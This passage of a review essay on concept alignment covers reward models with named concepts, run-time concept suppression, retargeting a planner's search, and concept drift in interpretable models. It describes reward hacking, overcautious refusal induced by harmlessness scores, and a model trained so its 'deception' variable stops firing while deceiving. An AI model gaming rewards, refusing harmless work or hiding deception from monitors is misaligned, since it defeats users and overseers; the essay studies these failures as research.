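| 0.99 | 0.1 | 990 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 180 | 10 |

In the first row, the bound allows the system to lose almost everything it could gain. In the second, the bound of 990 rules out nothing, because the system can lose at most the 100 there is to gain.

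The third row is Alice's case. She believes that trying to walk into the unlocked building would leave her where she is, but it would take her inside. Her probabilities for both outcomes are off by 1, so the mismatch is 2, the maximum. Because the formula uses the worst case, one overlooked door makes the bound useless for any discount of one third or more.

A large upper bound also doesn't prove that the loss is large. Rane and colleagues write that the risk "grows rapidly" with the discount, the maximum reward and the mismatch, but the bound can grow while the actual loss stays at zero. If Alice preferred fast food, for example, ignoring her construal would do no harm. The evidence that misread concepts can lead to misread values therefore comes from the example and the simulation, not the formula.

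### The same word for different concepts

The position paper *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) applies the argument to AI in general. It gives the example of young children, who think a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult and a child may both want to share juice fairly and still disagree about what is fair, because the child doesn't yet have the concept of volume. A machine that saw the child insist on the tall glass might wrongly infer that the child likes tall glasses.

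Two speakers can use the same words for different concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "a stage in a rabbit's life" or "undetached rabbit part", and the pointing is consistent with all three. Rane and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's fluent English doesn't show that it means what people mean. They also mention an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to snow in the background. This is the same kind of failure as the self-driving car that reads pedestrians as red lights.

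To fix this, they propose connecting words to vision, touch and other senses, and letting people and machines clear up misunderstandings in conversation, as people do with each other. They doubt that current training on human feedback achieves this. People rank a model's responses, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This feedback acts on the model's behaviour and may leave the concepts behind it unlike human ones.

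One proposed standard is that talking to an AI system should work as well as talking to a person. Two people can understand each other even if one pictures a red apple and the other a green one, so this standard doesn't require identical concepts. But people agree much less about concepts such as love and democracy, so the same standard would leave a lot of room for misunderstanding about values.

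### Whether human-like representations help

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether a system learns values faster if it represents the same similarities between actions as people do. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or wearing a scary costume to a costume party. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, fairness, honesty and popularity.

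The researchers also collected similarity ratings from 20 language models. They use "representational alignment" to mean the agreement between a model's ratings and the human ones, and measure it with a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.40.

A simple learning program then used one model's similarities, which it could not change. On each of 1,000 turns, it chose one of ten randomly selected actions and received a reward close to the average human rating. It trained on 25 of the actions. The researchers then switched off learning and tested it on the other 25.

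The program estimates the value of a new action from the ratings of similar ones. In the simplest case, there is one known action with rating $y$, its similarity to the new action is $k$, and the estimate is $ky$. Suppose stealing sweets has a rating of −3, on a scale where 0 is neutral, and its similarity to stealing a bicycle is 0.8. The estimate for stealing a bicycle is then −2.4, so the program can avoid it without trying it first. If the program's similarities differ from people's, it extends ratings to the wrong actions.

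More human-like similarities correlated with higher ratings on the new actions for nine of the ten values, with correlations from 0.23 for enjoyability to 0.63 for morality. The exception was difficulty, at −0.24. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because people differ so much in what they find difficult. They report very small p-values for most of these correlations, but 20 models alone couldn't produce such values for the weaker ones. They must have counted repeated runs with the same model as separate evidence, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest.

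A control experiment gives clearer evidence. It compared a program that used people's own similarity ratings with one that treated two actions as similar if their descriptions were about the same length. The table shows the results on the new actions.

| Value | Average rating, human similarities | Average rating, text length | Choices rated below 50, human similarities | Choices rated below 50, text length |
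|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 85 | 51 | 3 of 1,000 | 430 of 1,000 |
| Morality | 71 | 52 | 18 of 1,000 | 438 of 1,000 |
| Honesty | 72 | 48 | 75 of 1,000 | 547 of 1,000 |
| Compassion | 58 | 40 | 410 of 1,000 | 562 of 1,000 |

Human similarity judgments helped a great deal with fairness, morality and honesty, although the comparison was with text length, a very weak baseline. In another test, Wynn and colleagues gradually moved each model's similarities towards the human ones, and every model's performance improved. But even with the human judgments, the program chose an action rated as uncompassionate 41% of the time. The researchers call representational alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)".

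The effect was much weaker when nine large language models chose the actions themselves, with a correlation of only 0.1 between representational alignment and the average morality rating. Most of these models made less than one immoral choice per run on average, so the task was too easy to reveal much. Still, this suggests that a lack of human-like concepts doesn't limit such models in simple moral cases. The study provides little evidence about harder cases, or about people outside the United States, where all the raters lived.

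### Whether machines would learn human concepts anyway

Developers would have less work if machines learned human concepts on their own. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, proposes that they will. A gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but its angle of rotation is all one needs to predict the rest of the gearbox. According to the hypothesis, most physical systems have short summaries of this kind, people's everyday concepts are those summaries, and a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. These would include concepts of the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people.

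Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one observer's concepts must be translatable into another's. They consider two observers who make the same predictions about two parts of the world. Each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, and the two variables may differ. The first observer can be sure that the second's variable determines its own only if its own variable meets two conditions:

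- **Mediation:** once the variable is known, neither part gives any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out the variable.

The temperature of a gas is an example. Two distant portions of the gas have the same temperature, so we can measure it in either one. Once we know the temperature, the details of one portion don't help us predict the details of the other.

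The proof works because a variable that fully explains the connection must contain any information that both parts reveal. Both reveal the temperature, so the other observer's variable must contain it too. The redundancy condition is necessary because the other observer could use a complete description of one part as the hidden variable. A translation is then guaranteed only if the first observer's variable follows from that part alone.

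This result is useful but narrow. The observers have to make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts. Wentworth and Lorell also note that a variable meeting both of the theorem's conditions doesn't always exist. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) had already raised two objections to this line of work that also apply to the theorem. First, the choice of parts can change what information they share. For example, if two particles are always on the same side of a line, each one's position reveals the side. Describing the pair by its centre and the distance between the particles can remove that shared information. Second, a variable may contain a concept in a form that nobody can extract, as an encrypted message contains its text.

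Experiments can test whether minds converge. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports that brain activity in native speakers of three languages follows shared conceptual features, and that language models trained on different languages also converge on a shared structure. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on a single representation of the world as they become more capable.

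Work from 2026 suggests that the convergence is more limited:

- Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common similarity scores rise simply because networks get larger. After they corrected for this, most of the overall convergence disappeared, but networks still agreed on which items are close neighbours.
- *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds shared structure beyond close neighbours too, but the convergence weakens when the test requires distances to match more exactly.
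- *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models before and after they reach a decision. On a scale where 1 means the same structure, their similarity was 0.875 before and 0.274 after. Untrained networks with random weights scored even higher than trained ones, so much of the similarity comes from the networks' design and not from anything they learned.

Networks may also converge because they learn from people. In comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader points out that a system trained to predict English captions has to learn English concepts. This helps developers of language models, but it makes today's convergence weaker evidence about systems that learn mainly by trial and error.

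Another reader mentions traditional Polynesian navigators, who travel between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was a refuge for emergencies. So people with the same kind of brain can have concepts that others find very hard to understand. Wentworth replies that groups may use different concepts, but the possible concepts are distinct enough for people to pick out the right one from a few examples. Someone from a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but will learn it quickly when they see some.

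### Moral concepts

The hypothesis is less plausible for moral concepts than for physical ones. As one commenter argues, the concept "tree" depends mostly on trees, but "justice" also depends on people's social instincts, which have a long and partly accidental evolutionary history. A machine can't learn these instincts by studying the physical world, though it may learn about them from human writing.

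Language models seem to have learned some human moral concepts, but these concepts don't consistently guide what the models do. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers could identify "moral foundations", psychologists' categories such as care, fairness and loyalty, from the models' hidden states. It also describes studies which found that models' judgements of concrete cases didn't match the principles they endorsed, and that models changed their moral justifications to suit the apparent identity of the person asking.

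People also disagree about morality. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) compared language models' moral judgements with international surveys. The models tended to understate the differences between countries, and their judgements often matched the survey results poorly. A concept variable called "fairness" might therefore stand for a blend of views that few people hold, or for the view most common in the training text.

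### Sharing a concept without caring about it

Even if a machine shared all the relevant concepts, it might not share people's values. A con artist, for example, needs to understand trust very well. Sun and colleagues' chatbot recognised almost every harmful request, but an edit to its concepts could still make it comply.

The mathematics behind Wynn and colleagues' experiment makes the same point. With several known actions, their program's estimates for new actions are

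$$\hat{y}_{\text{new}} = K_*^{\top} K^{-1} y,$$

where $y$ contains the known ratings, $K$ the similarities among the known actions, and $K_*$ the similarities between known and new ones. Changing the sign of every rating changes the sign of every estimate. If a trainer rewarded stealing sweets with +3, the estimate for stealing a bicycle would be +2.4 instead of −2.4. A program with human-like similarities would learn to do harm just as efficiently as it learns to avoid it. Shared concepts help a machine learn whatever values its training rewards.

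Knowledge of how people see a situation can also be used against them. Rane and colleagues warn that a recommender system shouldn't infer that a customer likes expensive products when the customer doesn't know about a cheaper one. A system that models both preferences and construals could avoid this mistake and mention the cheaper product, but it could also use the same knowledge to choose which customers to overcharge.

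None of this contradicts Rane and colleagues, who call concept alignment a prerequisite but don't claim that it is enough. Even "prerequisite" is a little strong, since the standard method, which doesn't model anybody's construal, did well on walkers who understood the notches. In their conclusion, they write more cautiously that value alignment "may often be impossible" without concept alignment.

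The natural abstraction hypothesis leaves a similar gap. In the best case, an AI system would learn human values as a simple concept of their own. On Wentworth's view, as Chan and colleagues describe it, alignment would then mainly mean pointing the system at that concept, which would be much easier than defining human values from scratch. But someone would still have to point the system at it, and the system could represent human values perfectly while pursuing something else.

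## From named concepts to objectives

*Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023) splits value alignment into the technical question of how to encode values in a system and a normative question about the values themselves. Named concepts are mainly relevant to the technical question. Developers could train a model to score well on chosen concepts, suppress or amplify concepts while the model runs, or make a concept the goal of the model's planning.

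### Reward models with named parts

Developers often use a reward model to teach a language model what people prefer. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of responses A and B, their difference is a logit in the standard formula, so the probability that people prefer A is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$.

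An ordinary reward model gives only the score, so a developer can't see whether a response did well because it was correct or because it was long. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, propose a Concept Bottleneck Reward Model, which works in three steps:

1. One network reads the prompt and the response and estimates a score $c_k$ for each named quality, such as helpfulness, together with the uncertainty of that estimate.
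2. Another network reads only the prompt and sets a weight $w_k$ for each quality.
3. The reward is the weighted sum, $r = w_1 c_1 + \dots + w_K c_K$.

Suppose someone asks how to remove a wasps' nest from a roof. Answer A explains how to do it with a spray but makes it sound a little too easy. Answer B describes the dangers and recommends a professional. Suppose also that "helpful" has a weight of 3 and "honest" a weight of 1.

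| | Helpful | Honest | Harmless | Reward if "harmless" has weight 2 | Reward if "harmless" has weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 6.0 |

Raising the weight on "harmless" from 2 to 4 lowers the probability that the model prefers A from 55% to 35%. Above a weight of 2.5, the model favors the other answer, even though the concept scores for both answers stay the same. Two developers who agree on every concept score could therefore still train their language models to give opposite advice if they chose different weights.

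Letting the weights depend on the prompt makes sense, because honesty matters less in a short story than in a medical answer. But it leaves people without a single list of weights to inspect and approve. They can read the weights for any one prompt, but the network that computes them is as opaque as any other.

### Choosing which labels to request

Labelling every pair of responses for every quality would be expensive, so Laguna and colleagues let the model request the labels it needs most. A label states which of two responses is better on one quality. In each round the model requests 320 labels and then trains on them. The researchers compared four ways of choosing:

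- at random;
- where the estimated difference between the responses is most uncertain;
- where the quality strongly affects the reward, with a small bonus for uncertainty;
- where the label should teach the model most, which they call expected information gain.

To estimate the information gain, the procedure samples several versions of the model. Let $p$ be the probability each version gives that the first response is better, and let $H$ measure the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. The gain is

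$$H(\text{average } p) - \text{average } H(p).$$

If two versions give 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Each version alone has an uncertainty of only 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53. If both versions give 0.5, the gain is zero: they agree that the comparison is a toss-up, and a label would teach them little. (Laguna and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the gain negative. This is presumably a slip.)

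They tested the methods on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, using ten qualities that included correctness, verbosity, honesty and safety. Information gain improved the accuracy of the concept scores fastest, followed by the method based on the effect on the reward. Choosing by uncertainty alone made no significant difference. All four methods predicted preferences about equally well, so the better labels made the model easier to interpret without making it more accurate.

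When the researchers switched to Llama 3 8B to encode the text, extra concept labels brought little or no improvement. They suspect that this model had already been trained on UltraFeedback.

The experiment is a reasonable test of how to spend a labelling budget, but it provides little evidence about human values. A judge based on GPT-4o, not people, supplied the concept labels. Laguna and colleagues then calculated the preference labels as a linear combination of the ten concepts. This guaranteed that the concepts were complete and that a weighted sum was the right way to combine them, which are the assumptions most in doubt for real preferences. The researchers also didn't compare their model with an ordinary reward model or use it to train a language model.

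Other recent work replaces learned qualities with written principles. According to *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), Dineen and colleagues' QA-LIGN splits the reward into a separate check for each principle, and its developers report that this improves alignment. For each pair of responses, Li and colleagues apply the safety rules on which the two differ most. Such systems make it easier to see why one response was preferred, but someone still has to write the principles.

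### Suppressing concepts at run time

Guide Labs hopes to avoid much of this training. Its launch announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), advertises concept control as "replacing thousands of safety training examples". A month later, in March, Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) described a test on harmful requests about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. The company used two kinds of edit:

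- **Suppression:** find the concepts that are active while the model writes a harmful answer, and suppress them.
- **Response steering:** record the concept activations of the sentence "I cannot help with that" and impose them on the model when it answers a harmful prompt.

The share of prompts that produced harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs reports that this beat finetuning on 10,000 corrective examples.

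The drop is large, but 29% is still far too high for a safety measure. The finetuned model was a LLaMA 8B base model, so the comparison reflects differences in both method and model. Guide Labs gives a single figure for the two edits, so it is unclear how much suppression contributes.

Guide Labs reports no results for harmless requests, which is a more serious gap. If the company imposed the refusal pattern on every prompt, harmful answers would disappear, but the model would be useless. A person or another system has to decide which prompts get the edit, and most of the value judgement lies in that decision. Guide Labs acknowledges that it has only begun to stress-test the method and hasn't focused on the model's broader capabilities.

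*From Stories to Features* (2026) describes a more informative test, using ordinary models without a concept layer. The researchers took 520 harmful prompts with suffixes designed to defeat safety training, and steered the models along five safety-related directions as they answered. The average harmfulness score was 0.079 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.377 when it was steered in random directions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.201 and 0.332. With the same safety steering, neither Llama nor a Gemma model refused any of 100 harmless requests on safety grounds. So edits at run time can reduce harmful answers without making a model refuse everything. Requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program, would be a harder test.

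Suppressing concepts in Steerling-8B seems to control its vocabulary very well. In an outside test, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) reports that suppressing a group of related concepts drove the probability of the group's words close to zero. But instructions for making a bomb can be dangerous without containing the word "explosive". Madsen and colleagues say their concept library mostly describes the topics of texts. Values usually concern what people do with a topic, to whom and why, so suppressing topics is a crude way to express them.

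### Pointing a planner at a concept

A more ambitious idea is to give a system the right goal directly. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls this "Just Retarget the Search". Here "search" means a process that considers possible plans and picks the one that best serves a goal. The proposal rests on two assumptions:

- The system learns an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as human values, the user's intention or corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction).
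- It plans with a general-purpose search that can take any goal, much as a satnav can take any destination.

Developers would then find the concept and the search process, and make the concept the goal of the search. This would remove the inner alignment problem, which is that training may give a system a different goal from the one its developers intended. It would leave the outer alignment problem of choosing the right goal.

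Wentworth concedes that developers would probably have to build the goal from the system's own concepts rather than find it ready-made, and that they would have to repeat the procedure during training, before a partly formed search did any damage. Wentworth also guesses that the user's intention is easier to express this way than human values are, and doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

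In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah doubts that the systems that matter will contain such a search. Considering plans takes a lot of computation, so a model may come up with only ten and choose the best. Most of the outcome depends on how it came up with those ten. If all ten are ways to increase a company's profits, for example, choosing the kindest one will make little difference. Shah also points out that other safety methods can make some use of weak interpretability tools, while retargeting needs very good ones.

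Wentworth replies that general methods can generate good plans for many different goals. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful guide whatever the destination. People also switch goals easily. One of Wentworth's acquaintances has had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderate online debates and ship books abroad before Christmas. Shah eventually accepts that a system could work like this, but still expects real systems to depend more on shortcuts tuned to their training.

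Mark Xu gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised rules for judging whether a move helps to win. If someone asked it to keep as many pawns as possible instead, those rules would be useless. A system retargeted to human values might likewise be much less competent than one that kept its original goal. Another commenter thinks this may not matter much if developers can retarget all the relevant systems, because then none of them has to compete with a more efficient rival.

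*The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) argues that a system learns each concept only as precisely as its training requires, so even a successful search may find only a fuzzy concept. Its example is an 18th-century altruist who wants to know whether animals have souls before deciding whether to eat meat. The altruist probably cares about something closer to whether animals can suffer, but "soul" is the nearest concept available. A system aimed at a similarly fuzzy concept of human values might behave well until it learned more and had to settle what the concept meant.

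Concept layers like Steerling-8B's would do little to make retargeting possible, because they come after the part of the model where any search would happen.

For systems whose search process people have designed, Steven Byrnes suggests that developers go through the system's concepts and give each a high, low or neutral value. He lists deciding which value to give each concept as one of the open problems.

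### Are values weights on concepts?

Both Byrnes's version and concept-based reward models express values as numbers attached to concepts. A weighted sum is easy to read, but it can't represent some ordinary preferences.

Some depend on how qualities combine. Confidence makes a correct answer better and a wrong answer worse, so a person might rate four answers like this:

| | Confident | Cautious |
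|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong | 1 | 2 |

In a weighted sum, confidence adds the same amount to every answer. Here it has to add 1 in the top row and subtract 1 in the bottom row. Weights that depend on the prompt don't help, because all four answers respond to the same prompt. Developers could fix this case by adding a concept for "confidently wrong", but they would need another concept for every other combination that matters.

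Other values work as limits. In the wasp example with a weight of 2 on "harmless", a loss of 0.3 in harmlessness lowers the score by 0.6 points, and a gain of 0.2 in helpfulness offsets it. Someone who thinks that no amount of helpfulness can justify instructions for a bomb would reject such a trade. Raising the weight to 100 would rule it out, but then a difference of 0.05 in harmlessness would outweigh everything helpfulness and honesty could contribute, and the model would refuse to discuss kitchen knives.

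Written rules can express such limits directly. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* reviews POLARIS, which translates safety policies into formal logic and traces each test question it generates back to a rule. The paper also covers work by Alamdari and colleagues, who state constraints in a logic that can describe sequences of events and find that small models detect violations at least as well as leading language models. However, rules offer little guidance for choosing among the many responses that break none of them.

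Concepts such as cruelty, which philosophers call thick, pose a further difficulty because they describe and judge at once. A surgeon and a torturer may both cause severe pain, but only the torturer is cruel. To label an act as cruel, an annotator has to decide whether the suffering was justified, so the concept score already contains part of the value judgement before anyone chooses a weight. Developers could try to replace "cruel" with purely descriptive concepts, such as "causes pain" and "intends to cause pain". Philosophers disagree about whether this can work, and developers would soon need a long list of exceptions, such as sport, discipline and self-defence.

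"Harmless" is partly such a concept too. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found that reward models gave low scores to words for certain groups, including "homosexuals", "Black people" and "Jews". They suggest this may be an unintended effect of training for harmlessness. Insults often contain such words, so a model can learn to penalise the groups' names along with the insults. A developer who raised the weight of a "harmless" score with this flaw would make the bias worse.

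### When people disagree

People can disagree about the concepts, the weights or both. Even if they agree completely about the concepts, there may be no set of weights that represents them as a group. Suppose three people give three answers the same scores:

| | Helpful | Honest | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Answer B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Answer C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

One person cares only about helpfulness, another only about honesty and the third only about harmlessness. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single score can reproduce this, because it would have to rank A above B, B above C and C above A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) makes the point in general: for any reward,

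$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

To match the majorities in the example, the standard formula requires each difference in score to be about 0.69. The three differences would then add up to 2.08, but they must add up to zero. The best-fitting reward model therefore gives all three answers the same score, as if people were indifferent, although everyone in the group has strong preferences. Better concepts can't solve this, so developers need a rule for combining people's preferences, and choosing that rule is a political decision.

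Christian and colleagues had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed markedly, even between models that the same developer had trained for similar purposes. One-word answers are an unusual test, but the result suggests that developers who pick an off-the-shelf reward model are also picking a set of values, probably without knowing which.

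Defenders of visible weights can reply that the weights at least let people see such choices. A critic of the wasp example can say that "harmless" should have a weight of 4 and show which answers would change. With an ordinary reward model, the same critic could only object to the results. This is a good argument even if the weights don't capture anyone's values perfectly.

A user study in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* gives it some support. The researchers built a system that presents an answer as the result of a series of decisions, which users can see and change. In one task, participants wrote guidelines for how an AI assistant should handle a controversial or risky request. They first compared four sample answers and wrote a draft, then explored the decisions behind possible answers and wrote again. Participants said that the system helped them see those decisions and the alternatives.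 But the study had only 15 participants across three kinds of task, and they always used the new system last, when they had already thought about the question. The system also shows its decisions as sentences, which are easier to discuss than numbers.

Weights can mislead readers who don't know how much the scores vary. If nearly every answer scores between 0.9 and 1 for harmlessness, a weight of 4 usually changes the total by no more than 0.4. If scores for helpfulness range from 0 to 1, a weight of 3 can change it by 3. A company could truthfully report that harmlessness has the highest weight, even though helpfulness almost always determines which answer gets the highest total.

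### Satisfying the score and missing the value

A concept score is an estimate, and training favors responses that raise it. For example, a "helpful" score might add one point for every 100 words because longer answers in the training data tended to be more useful.

| Length in words | True helpfulness | "Helpful" score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 6 |
| 200 | 7 | 9 |
| 400 | 6 | 10 |
| 800 | 3 | 11 |

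Lengthening answers from 100 to 200 words improves both their helpfulness score and their actual quality. Beyond 200 words, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. With enough training, the language model will write 800-word answers that are less helpful but score higher than ever, which researchers call reward hacking.

Real training tends to follow the same course. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes how training against a reward model usually improves responses at first and later makes them repetitive or overcautious. Overcaution is to be expected from a "harmless" score, since a refusal rarely causes harm that the score measures.

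Reward models have many such weaknesses. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that rewording a response without changing its meaning can reverse a reward model's preference. In *reward-lens* (2026), researchers pushed the hidden state of the Skywork reward model towards the concept of agreement, and the reward rose linearly, by about one point per unit. A language model trained on that reward could presumably earn a higher reward by agreeing with the user. The researchers found no comparable link in ArmoRM, which combines scores for several named objectives. Its reward direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.08 with any of the six concepts they tested, compared with 0.34 for Skywork. ArmoRM may therefore be harder to exploit through any one of those concepts, but a language model could still exploit concepts the researchers didn't test.

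Miao and colleagues train a reward model that discards information irrelevant to people's preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked responses were far, in the reward model's internal representation, from the responses the language model gave before reinforcement learning. Penalising that distance during training reduced the hacking. However, the penalty doesn't distinguish responses that exploit the score from those that are unusually good, so it may also discourage real improvements.

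In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build the reward from a small number of active factors, which is closer to a concept bottleneck. They report substantially less hacking and a reward that is easier to interpret. But the factors have no human labels, and because neither the factors nor their weights can be negative, each factor can only add to the reward and cannot represent a fault that lowers it.

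Naming the parts of a reward should make reward hacking easier to notice. If the scores for helpfulness and verbosity rise together, a developer can investigate, or give verbosity a negative weight. But every named score is a learned estimate with errors. A language model penalised for verbosity could leave out necessary explanations, or find some other feature that raises the helpfulness score. Laguna and colleagues measured the accuracy of their concept scores on existing responses, not on responses from a language model trained to maximise those scores, where errors would do the most damage.

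## Whether concepts keep their meaning under new training and in new situations

When developers check a concept layer, they learn what its variables mean at that moment, for inputs like the ones they used. Later training can change the weights so that a variable called "medical context" responds to different posts than before. The inputs can also change while the weights stay the same, for instance when people start calling a drug by a nickname that never appeared in the training data.

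Madsen and colleagues argue that fixing the concept library before training limits how far models can differ. Every model built this way explains its outputs with the same list of concepts and the same sum, whatever its weights. But the variables behind those concept names can still change meaning, and something like this happened during the training of Steerling-8B.

### How Steerling-8B's concepts became entangled

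Steerling-8B's known and unknown concepts become entangled when they hold overlapping information. For example, the concept "fishing" might at first account for everything that fishing adds to the logit of "lure", but further training could shift part of that contribution to an unknown concept.

| | From "fishing" | From an unknown concept | Total | Total after setting "fishing" to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
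| Before | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| After | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The model writes the same text in both cases, so tests of its language ability wouldn't reveal the change. But switching off "fishing" now leaves almost half of the effect in place.

Madsen and colleagues use the independence loss to track entanglement. This loss rises as the known and unknown parts vary together. It stayed low for most of the main training run, then rose sharply in the final third to a peak of about 2.7. They expected some of the run's problems to correct themselves and let it continue.

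They later checked their training schedules and found that two changes had coincided with the rise. The masking schedule had begun to hide most of the text, and the output had come to depend more on the model's own concept estimates and less on the correct labels. They concluded that the two parts had settled on overlapping information because the model had less supervision. This is plausible, but the only evidence is the timing, and the run can't show how much each change mattered. The problem also hadn't appeared in their smaller trial runs, so developers can't rely on such runs to reveal it.

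For mid-training, they changed the loss. The original version compared the known part $\hat{k}$ with the unknown part that reached the output. By this stage that was always the model's own estimate, $\hat{u}$, and the training procedure stops corrections to it from flowing back into the transformer. As a result, the loss put no pressure on the residual $\varepsilon$. The new version has a term for each:

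$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}(\hat{u},\hat{k}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}(\varepsilon,\hat{k}).$$

The independence loss between the known and unknown parts fell by 19%, but the new formula may not explain the whole drop. Mid-training also changed the masking, the training text and the number of concepts that can be active at once. Limiting the active concepts could affect the loss by itself, because the loss depends on how large the entries are.

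The improvement didn't survive instruction tuning.

| Measure | Better if | After main run | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence loss | lower | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Label match | higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

When Madsen and colleagues instruction-tuned their model, two of the three interpretability measures improved slightly, but the independence loss rose by 85%, to above its earlier peak. They say that the tuning "maintains interpretability requirements" and describe the rise as a decrease, though they correctly add that the known and unknown concepts now overlap more. They suggest that concepts are harder to predict in conversations because an answer can involve quite different concepts from the question, while neighbouring passages of a document usually share concepts.

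Instruction tuning still applied the independence loss to the model's answers, so keeping such a loss doesn't guarantee that concepts stay separate. This stage left out the steering losses, so it didn't directly train the model to keep responding to edits.

### Training a model to look interpretable

In response to Guide Labs' announcement of Steerling-8B, a poster on an online forum called the model's concept loss an obvious example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. The poster worried that a model trained this way might appear interpretable even though the concepts it displays have no causal effect on its decisions.

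Suppose developers penalise a model whenever its "deception" variable is active. Training can lower the penalty by making the model less deceptive or by making the variable less sensitive to deception, and someone watching only the variable can't tell which happened. The second outcome resembles reward hacking, but it also makes the variable less useful for detecting the problem.

This objection applies less to Steerling-8B's concept loss than to the deception penalty. The concept loss trains each variable to match labels that a separate model assigned to the text, so the loss would get worse if a variable stopped tracking its concept. The objection applies more strongly to Madsen and colleagues' idea for future work, in which rewards would depend on the concepts a model uses.

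On the point about causal effects, defenders of the design can also argue that the concept variables lie on the path to the output, so an active concept affects the output, whereas a separate display of concepts might not.

However, this reply shows only that the variable has an effect. Its label may be wrong, and the unknown concepts and the residual also affect the output. An explanation that "politeness" added 0.5 to a logit could be accurate even if an unlabelled concept determined the answer.

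The published measures can't settle whether concepts keep their meaning, because most of them are training targets or close to them. Training directly minimises the concept loss and independence loss, and dropout on the residual encourages a higher concept contribution. Steering training pushes each concept towards words typical of it, which is nearly what the label match measures. The label match hardly rose during mid-training, so there is little sign that steering training inflated it. Still, a test that played no part in training would provide much stronger evidence.

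### Leakage poisoning

Even if training stops, the model will receive inputs unlike its training data. Human corrections should be especially useful for these inputs, for example when an X-ray is noisy but a doctor can still read it. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that many newer concept models make poor use of corrections in these cases.

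In a standard concept bottleneck, each concept is a single number, and a correction replaces it with a constant. A concept embedding model instead represents each concept with a list of numbers, which can carry useful information that the concept labels leave out. For every image, the network computes one list to use if the concept is present and another if it is absent. A correction selects the right list, but that list still depends on the image. If the image is noisy, the list may be unlike any that the model's last step was trained on. In this failure, called leakage poisoning, information that normally improves predictions makes them worse, even after someone has corrected every concept.

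They tested it by adding random specks to images and taking the corrections from the datasets' labels. The table gives accuracy with 143 concepts on CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday photographs.

| Model | Clean images, no corrections | Clean images, all concepts corrected | Noisy images, all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 77.0% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 80.1% | 90.6% | 75.3% |

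Corrections still helped the embedding model a lot, since it got only 33% of the noisy images right without them. But it ended up 14 percentage points behind the simpler standard bottleneck. The standard bottleneck's two scores are identical because its last step receives only the concept values, which are all correct after the corrections.

The embedding model is sometimes a better choice than the standard bottleneck. With only a quarter of the bird concepts, the standard bottleneck identified 56% of species on clean images, compared with 74% for the embedding model.

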